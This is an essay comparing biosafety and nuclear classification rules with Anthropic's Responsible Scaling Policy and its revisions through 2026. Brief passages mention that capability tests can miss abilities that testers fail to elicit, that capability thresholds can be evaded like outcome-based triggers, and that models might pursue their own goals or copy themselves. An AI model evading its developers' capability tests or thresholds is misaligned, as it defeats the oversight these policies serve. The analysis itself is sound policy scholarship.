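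The rule also depends on an institution noticing that its agent is new. A scientist who regards a virus as a minor variant of a listed one will start from the listed virus's classification and never write to NIH. Starting work without a required approval is a violation, but the institution itself is responsible for reporting it to NIH.

### Lowering a biosafety level

A committee can impose stricter precautions than the rules require without anyone's permission and without proof that the agent is more dangerous than people think. To impose lighter ones, it needs evidence, such as published results or the laboratory's own data showing that the agent is weakened, and often NIH's approval.

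The current rules have one exception to the requirement for NIH's approval. A committee may approve BSL-1 without NIH for some experiments that copy DNA from disease-causing microbes into harmless ones. NIH leaves this exception out of its comparison of the old and new rules. The draft would require approval only for first requests concerning RG3 and RG4 agents. NIH would publish each approval, and other committees could then allow the same work without asking again. One biosafety professional in ABSA International's survey had asked for such a database, so that institutions would not have to request approvals that others already had.

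The reason for treating the two directions differently is that the costs of a mistake fall on different people. Suppose BSL-3 adds $50,000 to the cost of a project. If the modified microbe is as dangerous as its parent, work at BSL-2 will on average do $50 million of damage, mostly outside the laboratory. Let *p* be the probability that it is that dangerous. For society as a whole, lowering the level is worthwhile if

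*p* × $50,000,000 < $50,000,

which means *p* must be below 0.1%. But if the institution would bear only 1% of the damage, it compares $50,000 with *p* × $500,000, and lowering saves it money whenever *p* is below 10%. These figures are invented, but any institution that bears a small part of the damage will be too willing to lower the level. An institution that is 95% sure its strain is harmless would go ahead, and an outside reviewer should stop it. When an institution raises a level, it pays for the extra precautions itself, so there is less need for a check.

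Classifying an agent too high is also easier to notice than classifying it too low. People who work under needless precautions face the inconvenience every day and complain, but inadequate precautions may go unnoticed until someone falls ill.

The argument is weaker when other people bear the burden of the extra caution, for example by waiting longer for a vaccine. It also makes levels easy to raise and slow to lower. The mosquito-borne West Nile and St Louis encephalitis viruses moved to RG2 only when NIH (2024) amended its guidelines after a 62-day comment period, effective 30 September 2024. According to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a university summary, the change was meant to bring the guidelines into line with the CDC and NIH manual, which already recommended different starting precautions for these viruses.

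### SARS-CoV-2: an interim tier that lasted four and a half years

The virus that causes COVID-19 was new to science in January 2020, but NIH's list already covered it. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* explains that every coronavirus is in RG2 except SARS-CoV, which caused the 2003 outbreak, and MERS-CoV, a deadly virus that people catch from camels. Those two are in RG3. Read literally, the list put the new virus in RG2, alongside the coronaviruses that cause colds. But its closest relative on the list was SARS-CoV, an RG3 virus with which it shares about four-fifths of its genome.

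WHO's interim guidance of 12 February 2020 based the containment level for SARS-CoV-2 on the activity. Laboratories could use BSL-2 for diagnostic tests that did not grow the virus, but growing it called for a containment laboratory with inward airflow, roughly BSL-3. CDC issued its own interim guidelines in May. NIH's later account of them mentions only BSL-3, but the guidelines also allowed routine diagnostic testing at BSL-2, without which mass testing would have been impossible.

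NIH followed CDC and told biosafety committees that the virus "best meets the definition of a RG3 agent", as a starting point for their own assessments. NIH based this on the outbreak, the virus's unknown properties and the limited data. East Tennessee State University's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidance* reproduces NIH's warning that the classification might change with new information, for example about treatments or an effective vaccine.

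Much of the burden fell on institutions without BSL-3 laboratories. Wayne State University's *Guidelines for Research involving SARS-CoV-2* states that the university had no such laboratory, so its scientists could not infect animals with the virus or genetically modify it. A request to use a lower level had to go to NIH before the university's committee could consider it. Many researchers elsewhere used pseudoviruses, which are harmless viruses carrying the surface protein of SARS-CoV-2. They could use these at BSL-2 to test whether antibodies blocked infection, but not to study how the real virus multiplied or caused disease.

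According to University of Michigan's *Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* (2025), NIH withdrew the virus's interim classification on 20 December 2024, after a working group from several agencies had reviewed the evidence on the virus, the population's immunity and the available medicines. This was four years after the first vaccines and 55 months after CDC's May 2020 guidelines. The virus is now classified as RG2 by default, although committees can still require stricter precautions, for instance for an uncharacterised variant.

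The virus ended up in the tier that a literal reading of the list would have given it at the start. The interim tier was still a reasonable precaution given what people knew. Risk groups depend partly on immunity and treatment, and in May 2020 hardly anyone was immune and there was no vaccine. Nobody can say how many laboratory infections the precaution prevented.

The length of the interim classification is harder to defend. NIH had said in advance which developments might change it, and those developments happened within a year. But NIH had set no date for a review. New variants gave NIH some reason to wait, though probably not until the end of 2024. The draft policy limits a committee's approval of a project to three years, after which the scientists must register it again. A similar limit on interim classifications would have forced NIH to renew this one or drop it.

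### The anthrax samples of 2014

Everyone knew they were uncertain about SARS-CoV-2. By contrast, in June 2014, scientists at CDC in Atlanta believed they had killed a batch of anthrax bacteria and moved it to laboratories not equipped for live ones. The agency's internal review, CDC (2014), describes the incident in unusual detail.

A CDC laboratory that prepared for bioterrorism was testing a faster way to identify bacteria, using a machine that recognises each species by its proteins. On 5 June, a scientist made extracts from eight dangerous microbes at BSL-3. The method relied on chemicals to kill the bacteria, and came from another CDC laboratory that had used it on three species of *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, forms spores, which are dormant cells that survive treatment fatal to ordinary bacteria.

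To check that the extracts were dead, the scientist put some of each on a nutrient plate after ten minutes of treatment and watched for growth. The other laboratory had waited 48 hours before reading its plates. Because of a misunderstanding on the telephone, the scientist waited only 24, saw no growth, and on 6 June moved the extracts to a BSL-2 room next door. Material from them then went to two more BSL-2 laboratories. In one, according to a timeline from CDC, staff used nitrogen to blow loose flakes off a sample plate, which could have put particles into the air.

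The mistake came to light by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the test plates and throw them away after the first reading, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague went to dispose of them and found anthrax growing on one. CDC concluded that it would not have discovered the incident if the door had opened.

Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014) reported that about 75 staff were under observation or receiving antibiotics by 19 June. None had fallen ill by 10 July. The samples that left the BSL-3 room had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the material on the plate had spent ten minutes, so growth on the plate did not prove that the samples contained live anthrax. CDC repeated the 24-hour treatment on a concentrated preparation of 50,000 spores, and four colonies grew,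 a survival rate of about one in 12,500. The review concluded that exposure was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

The plate test was weak evidence even without the misunderstanding. Suppose an extract holds four live spores and a scientist spreads a tenth of it on a plate. The chance that none of the four lands there is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

so about two times in three the plate stays clean while the tube contains live anthrax. Damaged spores may also grow slowly, and chemicals carried over from the extract may hold them back. For these reasons CDC doubted that waiting the full 48 hours would have prevented the incident. Finding growth proves that something is alive, but finding none is only as convincing as the test is sensitive, much as an AI model may fail a capability test because the testers did not draw the ability out.

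The scientist concluded that the tube no longer contained live anthrax, and nobody reviewed that conclusion. A request to handle live anthrax at BSL-2 would have needed evidence and drawn objections, but nobody had made one. CDC found no approved written plan for the experiment and no procedure for certifying that such material was dead. Two published papers on the same technique had called for filtering anthrax extracts to remove spores, and one had reported that formic acid treatment alone did not sterilise the extracts. The supervisor had also chosen dangerous strains, although harmless ones would have done, since the machine could not tell strains of one species apart, according to its maker.

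CDC had a warning in 2006, when the same laboratory sent out vials of anthrax DNA that proved to contain live bacteria. It responded with new rules, including a signature from the lead scientist before any DNA from such bacteria left the laboratory. The 2014 extracts were for protein analysis, so the scientist thought the DNA procedure, which included a filtering step, did not apply. The rules covered DNA preparations, although any preparation could contain live spores.

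Labels can also be wrong from the start. As early as 2001, CDC was sending other laboratories a strain of *Brucella* that it believed to be a weakened vaccine strain, which is exempt from the select agent regulations. In 2009, better tests showed that it was a different strain that the regulations did cover. In early 2014, a CDC influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the dangerous H5N1 and shipped it to another government laboratory. CDC reported that the error appeared to pose no safety risk because everyone had handled the virus at BSL-3 with enhancements throughout, which was stricter than the label called for.

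On 11 July 2014, CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories while it wrote new procedures. These would require the sending laboratory to confirm by a proven method that the material was dead, and the receiving laboratory to check again. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site at Dugway, Utah, had also been sending out live anthrax spores for more than a decade, thinking it had killed them with radiation. Since 2017, federal rules have required a validated method and a signed certificate before a laboratory can treat a select agent as inactivated.

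### Nuclear licence conditions for a single site

Nuclear regulators can usually identify a material by measuring it. The difficult cases are materials that don't suit the rules for their category, such as plutonium spread thinly through waste. The NRC handles these by adding conditions to the site's licence. Its regulations allow it to impose any requirement it considers necessary to protect health, guard against theft or serve national security. It can also grant exemptions that are lawful, safe and in the public interest.

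A waste site in Utah received an exemption from limits on how much nuclear material it could hold. The NRC lets many states regulate small amounts of nuclear material themselves, up to 350 g of uranium-235 or 200 g of either uranium-233 or plutonium. For mixtures, the fractions of each limit must add up to no more than one. The limits are meant to keep a site from holding enough for a chain reaction. They suited laboratories but not Envirocare, the company that ran the Utah site and buried lightly contaminated soil and rubble there by the trainload. At one gram of uranium-235 per tonne, 350 tonnes of soil would reach the limit, although material that dilute cannot sustain a chain reaction.

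In 1999 the NRC exempted the company from the limit on total mass and limited the concentration in the waste instead. It also restricted materials such as beryllium and graphite, which make a chain reaction easier. The new conditions addressed the same hazard with a measure that suited the material.

The Utah conditions were public, so other companies could see what the agency would accept, and critics could check its reasoning. The extra security conditions for HALEU are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether similar sites face similar requirements. NIH's plan to publish its decisions on lower containment is closer to the Utah approach.

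Like NIH, the NRC treats stricter and looser precautions differently. A company may change its security plan without prior approval if the change does not make the plan less effective, and it reports the change afterwards. It must get approval before making a change that would weaken the plan. Because the company judges whether a change would weaken the plan, a mistaken judgement can bypass approval here too.

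## Oversight of research whose hazard is not yet known

Gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a microbe more dangerous, is the closest biological parallel to training a frontier AI model, because overseers of both must choose precautions before anyone knows what the work will produce. A laboratory can look up the precautions for wild H5N1 bird flu, but when a scientist alters the virus to see whether it could spread between mammals, the hazard depends on how the experiment turns out. Since 2011, American officials have rewritten the rules for this research several times, gradually replacing a list of dangerous microbes with a list of dangerous results.

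### From the ferret experiments to the 2024 policy

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. Fouchier's team introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it infected animals in neighbouring cages. The remaining mutations arose by natural selection, so nobody chose them in advance. Many scientists feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

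The US government responded by attaching conditions to its funding of research on H5N1 and 14 other agents, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013). A project needed special review only if it used one of those 15 agents and was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or helping it infect new hosts. No coronavirus was on the list, although the SARS coronavirus had killed nearly 800 people in 2003.

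In 2014 the Obama administration paused gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, as Reason (2025) recounts, and a 2017 framework replaced the pause. Under the framework, which had no list of agents, officials reviewed a project if scientists were likely to enhance a pathogen that was both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people. COVID-19 made the virulence condition look too narrow, because the disease killed millions although it kills only a small share of the people it infects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the government's biosecurity advisers had proposed reviewing a wider range of pathogens.

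The word "enhance" also caused trouble, because a rule about enhancement can't be applied without choosing a baseline. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the Omicron spike protein onto the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, while the original strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none, so the hybrid was enhanced relative to Omicron but not to the original. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), and the university replied that it had not needed any.

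In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that required review of two kinds of research. The first was work with a listed agent that was expected to produce one or more of nine specified outcomes. The list was much longer than before, covering every select agent, every RG4 microbe and many in RG3. The second was any work likely to create or use a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", whatever the starting microbe. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus and found it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance.

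The longer list still depended partly on local judgement. At the University of Utah, a committee assessed any agent that had no risk group or biosafety level, and the agent counted as listed if it needed BSL-3 or BSL-4. A committee that chose BSL-2 would therefore also keep its own university's project off the list.

Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement within 120 days and a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined such research by its possible outcomes and did not name any microbes. That June, NIH told grant-holders to review their projects by the end of the month, according to a University of Maine notice to its staff. The White House missed the 120-day deadline by more than ten months.

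The suspension, which used an outcome-based trigger, stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis researchers often study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, which may explain why so many of their projects were stopped. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so these were not the kind of experiments that had alarmed people in 2011.

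### Seven outcomes and a test of consequences

The United States Government (2026) dated its new policy 20 July and released it on the 28th. It applies to research that could have one or more of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
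4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or its ability to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

The 2012 rules had almost the same seven outcomes, and Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them appeared in a 2004 report from the US National Academies. The change is that the outcomes now apply to every biological agent, whereas the 2012 rules covered 15.

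By itself, the list would cover much harmless work. Biologists routinely insert a gene for antibiotic resistance into bacteria so that they can kill the cells that failed to take up the new DNA. If the bacterium causes even mild disease, this arguably matches the third outcome. The policy therefore adds a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

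Research classification now depends on the consequences test instead of the agent list, and the test requires more judgement. According to a footnote, scientists should weigh possible harm against the benefit of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. Two reviewers who agree on how dangerous an experiment is could therefore classify it differently if one expects more benefit from a resulting vaccine.

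Another footnote specifically places "mirror organisms" under the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Nobody has made one, so their effects would be hard to forecast from experience. Naming them avoids having to argue in every case about whether they belong under that outcome.

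### "Dangerous" and "potential" research

Where serious consequences are possible, the probability of one of the seven outcomes decides what happens next.

| Probability of a listed outcome | Class | Federal funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scientists seek it, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of it | Dangerous | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | Potential | Possible after independent review |
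| Technically possible, but experts think it highly unlikely | Neither | Ordinary rules |

The policy does not define these phrases numerically. NRC staff can assign a number to "highly unlikely" for accidents at fuel plants because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but virologists have no comparable data on a mutation that nobody has made.

The class depends on intent as well as probability. Work meant to make a virus more transmissible is in the prohibited class even if it will probably fail. Making the same mutations to learn how a protein folds would be in the "potential" class if experts saw a real but modest chance of increased transmission.

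For a "potential" project, the lead scientist and a review group at the institution first write a short analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and review group write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that no dangerous research takes place, for example by testing a mutation in a harmless pseudovirus instead of the live virus. Stronger containment alone would not be enough, because the policy requires the plan to avoid the dangerous result.

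The plan then goes to a single review body for the whole government, which should answer within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 for urgent work in a declared emergency or for national security. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies will set it up and its members will include government officials. It is independent mainly of the scientists and the particular office that wants to fund them. It recommends whether to fund the work, and the agency makes the decision.

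### Attestations, audits and the duty to stop

The oversight described above depends on a scientist noticing that a project belongs in one of the classes. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency is supposed to look for cases that the scientist and the institution missed.

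The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. Nothing requires it to reach that ceiling, which would be very expensive. NIH alone receives more than 50,000 applications for research grants a year, and a quarter of those would be 12,500 audits. Suppose 20 of the 50,000 negative attestations are wrong, and the body audits 2%. The chance that its sample includes none of the 20 is

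0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so in two years out of three the audit would find nothing, however carefully the auditors read. Even at the full 25%, they would see only about five of the 20.

The threat of punishment may do more than the audits to make people comply. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns of potential liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for defrauding the government and lets private citizens sue on its behalf for a share of the money. A technician is more likely than an auditor in Washington to know that an attestation is false, and would have a financial reason to report it.

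The duty to assess continues after the work begins. If a funded project may have become dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This rule suits surprises like the Australian mousepox virus of 2001, whose creators could truthfully have attested beforehand that they expected nothing dangerous. But a virus still exists after the work stops, and the policy sets no detailed procedure for what to do with it.

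Scientists also face penalties for failing to "recognize" an unexpected danger. This encourages them to report doubtful results, but it may also discourage them from running tests that could reveal a danger. For example, a virologist who never tests an altered virus in ferrets will not learn that it spreads between them.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Scientists may write software that designs a new virus, and the policy applies only when a proposal includes making the virus. This exemption keeps a huge amount of ordinary computational biology out of review, and a design on a computer can't infect anyone. However, the policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible consequences of laboratory work, and a reliable design for a more transmissible virus would be such a hazard even before anyone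 made the virus. A group of officials will monitor the overlap between biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a project.

### Lists against outcomes

A list of agents is much easier to apply than a judgment about an experiment's risk. A laboratory can sequence a sample to find out whether it contains Ebola virus, and an inspector can repeat the test. Deciding whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a virus more transmissible requires a forecast, and the surest way to settle a disagreement about the forecast is to do the experiment. A list becomes less clear when scientists alter a listed virus, because someone has to decide how much it can change before it counts as a different one.

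Lists omit hazards that their writers did not foresee. Mousepox does not infect people, so it would not appear on a list of human pathogens, but the Australian result suggested a way to make smallpox worse. In another case, a privately funded laboratory told CDC that it planned to combine the original SARS virus with SARS-CoV-2. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the work would have gone ahead unnoticed had the laboratory not volunteered the information. In November 2021 the government added such hybrids to the select agent list. An outcome-based rule could have covered the project from the start, but only if it had also applied to privately funded research.

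A wider trigger costs more because many more people have to consider whether their work meets it. Under the 2012 rules, a scientist who studied yeast could see immediately that they did not apply. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must now evaluate all their life-science research, set up a review group of at least five experts and train researchers every year. Because dangerous experiments are rare, the cost of finding each one will be high, but one escaped pandemic virus could cost trillions of dollars.

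Scientists can evade either kind of trigger. They can avoid a list by working on an unlisted relative of a listed microbe. Under an outcome-based rule, they can describe a project as a study of how mutations affect a protein and leave out that they expect some of the mutations to help the virus spread. An outcome-based rule may be easier to evade than a list, because scientists can rewrite the proposal without changing the experiment. Capability thresholds in AI companies' policies are also outcome-based triggers, so they can be evaded in the same way.

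The two kinds of trigger work better together because a short list gives a quick answer for the worst known agents and an outcome-based test covers the rest. The 2024 policy was built roughly this way. A bill published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith would instead write a list of outcomes into law and let an independent board add new categories of research by majority vote, provided it published them. Officials could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, and scientists could still read the current list before planning an experiment.

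### The critics and the government's case

Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was far less sure about its successor. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes his view that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He supports tighter control of this research, so his objection is to the policy's vagueness. Under the same wording, a lenient agency could decide that almost nothing has a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, and a strict one could stop much of the work on drug resistance.

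Others object to the prohibition itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broad categories of research would impede responses to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in facilities and training. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters she thought the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on infectious disease research. The 40 suspended projects are a tiny part of NIH's portfolio, but that number doesn't measure any chilling effect, because nobody counts the proposals that scientists decide not to write.

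The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent body, argues for focusing on the "potential consequences of research rather than a limited list of pathogens", in a summary quoted by Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. The government also maintains that some experiments should not take place anywhere because their risks clearly outweigh their benefits. It says the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism.

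Researchers still disagree about how much the banned experiments have contributed. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential to detecting, preventing and treating possible pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenged them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped to develop. A contribution is easier to show for surveillance than for vaccines, since laboratories check wild H5N1 strains for mutations seen in the ferret experiments. Whether that benefit justified the risk depends on how likely an escape was, and estimates vary enormously.

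### Implementation by October 2026

Most of the system does not exist yet. Counting from 20 July, the agencies have until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline. Its opening section allows 180 days, which would run to 16 January 2027, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. NIH is consulting on its separate draft biosafety policy.

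The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place, and in early September NIH's website still listed the flagged projects as paused. Once both are in place, institutions must still have their own procedures ready before submitting a "potential" project to an agency, and they have until 16 January to set up review groups. A tuberculosis team that stopped work in the summer of 2025 may therefore wait more than a year and a half before the 90-day review can begin.

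## AI Safety Levels: what was taken from biosafety and what was changed

An AI developer cannot be sure what a large training run will produce, just as a virologist cannot be sure what altering a virus will do. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) tried to prepare for this with a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which "scaling" means making models more capable. The company modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times, and little of the original system of levels remained.

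### The levels of 2023

Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes directly caused by a model, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level paired a kind of model with two sets of measures. Containment measures addressed the danger of merely possessing the model, which someone might steal, and deployment measures addressed the danger of letting people use it.

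| Level | Kind of model | Containment | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers, tests for signs of ASL-3 | Rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, a way to report flaws |
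| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or limited ability to act autonomously | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists and make theft expensive for a state | Expert testers try and fail to get seriously dangerous help, automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

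The measures were cumulative, as they are in biosafety. Anthropic placed its own model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2.

Anthropic sorted models by hazard. It counted whatever a model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore did not lower its level, because a thief could undo that teaching for less. Better defences outside the company could lower the level, much as a new treatment can in principle move a microbe to a lower risk group. Anthropic specified in a footnote that equally dangerous models at other companies would not lower the level, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

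In another footnote the company explained that "ASL-3" referred mainly to a set of safety measures, as "BSL-3" does, but that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-3 as well. Laboratory workers had used the same shorthand when they treated a microbe's risk group as its biosafety level.

Anthropic acknowledged that its system differs greatly from biosafety because the pathogens handled at the highest biosafety levels already exist, while nobody had yet built a model that belonged in the upper ASLs. It compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it".

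### The promises to define the next level and to pause

Since nobody could examine an ASL-4 model, Anthropic promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, those for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on. NIH's draft policy has a similar rule for new microbes, but an outside agency classifies them, while Anthropic would write its own tests.

The company also promised to pause training, or delay releasing a model, whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, describes this as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

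To pause in time, it had to notice danger early. Anthropic therefore set its tests to trigger below the level that worried it, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It would repeat the tests at every fourfold increase. Suppose a model first triggers a test at an effective compute of *T*, so that the real danger starts at 6*T*. In the worst case, the developers test the model when it is just short of *T*, find nothing, and test it again just short of 4*T*. The margin left is then

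6*T* / 4*T* = 1.5.

But if the true gap between the test threshold and the dangerous level were only threefold, the model would by then have exceeded the dangerous level by a third.

A triggered test did not always lead to a long pause, because Anthropic could conclude that the test had been too strict, write a new one, amend the policy and carry on. It also reserved the right to loosen the whole scheme in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

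### October 2024: "ASL" stops meaning a model

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures and no longer applies the term to models. A separate list of capability thresholds determines when a model needs a higher standard. This replaced the single scale with something closer to the two used in biosafety, with thresholds in place of risk groups. Anthropic made the change so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities.

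Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows the benefit of setting security and deployment requirements separately. A model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed the ASL-3 measures for both. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. This second threshold did not require the ASL-3 deployment measures, which are aimed at misuse by customers. Laboratories similarly mix levels when they use BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room.

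A biosafety committee considers the planned procedure before choosing a level, whereas each of Anthropic's thresholds led directly to a named standard. Anthropic instead varied the requirements within the ASL-3 standard according to how a model would be used. A model available to the public had to withstand intensive attacks by expert testers, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal work and sufficiently trusted outsiders. Biosafety similarly allows lighter precautions for testing hantavirus patients' serum.

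Anthropic also removed the sixfold buffer and a rule about how much computation to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. The company would now argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than improve their methods.

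In 2023 a model would have reached ASL-3 if it completed half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. By 2024 Anthropic no longer thought this level of ability required ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for further tests. NIH had similarly relaxed its early rules for spliced DNA.

Alongside the new version, Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict it with confidence.

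SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards and lowered Anthropic's grade. It objected that Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions, which would make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments. This criticism is stronger for the removal of a three-month deadline, which anyone could check, than for the removal of a buffer, which nobody could measure and which added little but the appearance of rigour.

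### March 2025: no more promise to define the next level

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to write the tests for each level before reaching the level below. It said the promise added unnecessary complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

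It is reasonable to set levels separately for each dangerous ability. A model might automate a great deal of research and still give little help to someone planning a poisoning, and a single scale would have to rate it by its most dangerous ability and require every safeguard at that level. A single scale suits microbes better because they do harm mostly through infection, so the same cabinet and ventilation protect against nearly all of it. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with theft and sabotage.

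But microbes don't fall naturally into four groups either; committees drew those lines because laboratories needed them. The argument is also much stronger against having levels than against having a deadline. Anthropic could have kept the deadline by promising to write tests for the next threshold in each domain before a model reached the current one.

The old promise would have come due in May 2025, when the company first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The March update did add a threshold above ASL-3, for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Version 2.2 assigned this threshold to ASL-4 but left the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

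Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that May. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders of any kind. Anthropic thought the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users who had found a reliable way around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. A biosafety committee might make a similar argument based on how the harm would reach people, but it would usually need NIH's approval for the change, while Anthropic needed only its own board's.

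### February 2026: arguments in place of lists

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had worked in part, since it had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. It had been less successful at creating agreement about how dangerous models were. Models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, and this uncertain evidence had made a weak case for government action. Governments had also been more interested in competitiveness.

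Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels by itself. It cited a report by RAND, the American research institute, on protecting model weights. RAND's top security level is meant to withstand the most capable states, and the report describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

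Anthropic has stopped writing lists of controls for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, calls such lists "overly rigid" and keeps "ASL" only as a name for safeguards already in use. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what the whole industry ought to do. The industry recommendations call for "a strong argument" that a particular harm will not become significantly more likely. For the threshold on help with known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that neither customers nor anyone who steals the model weights will become much more able to cause a catastrophe.

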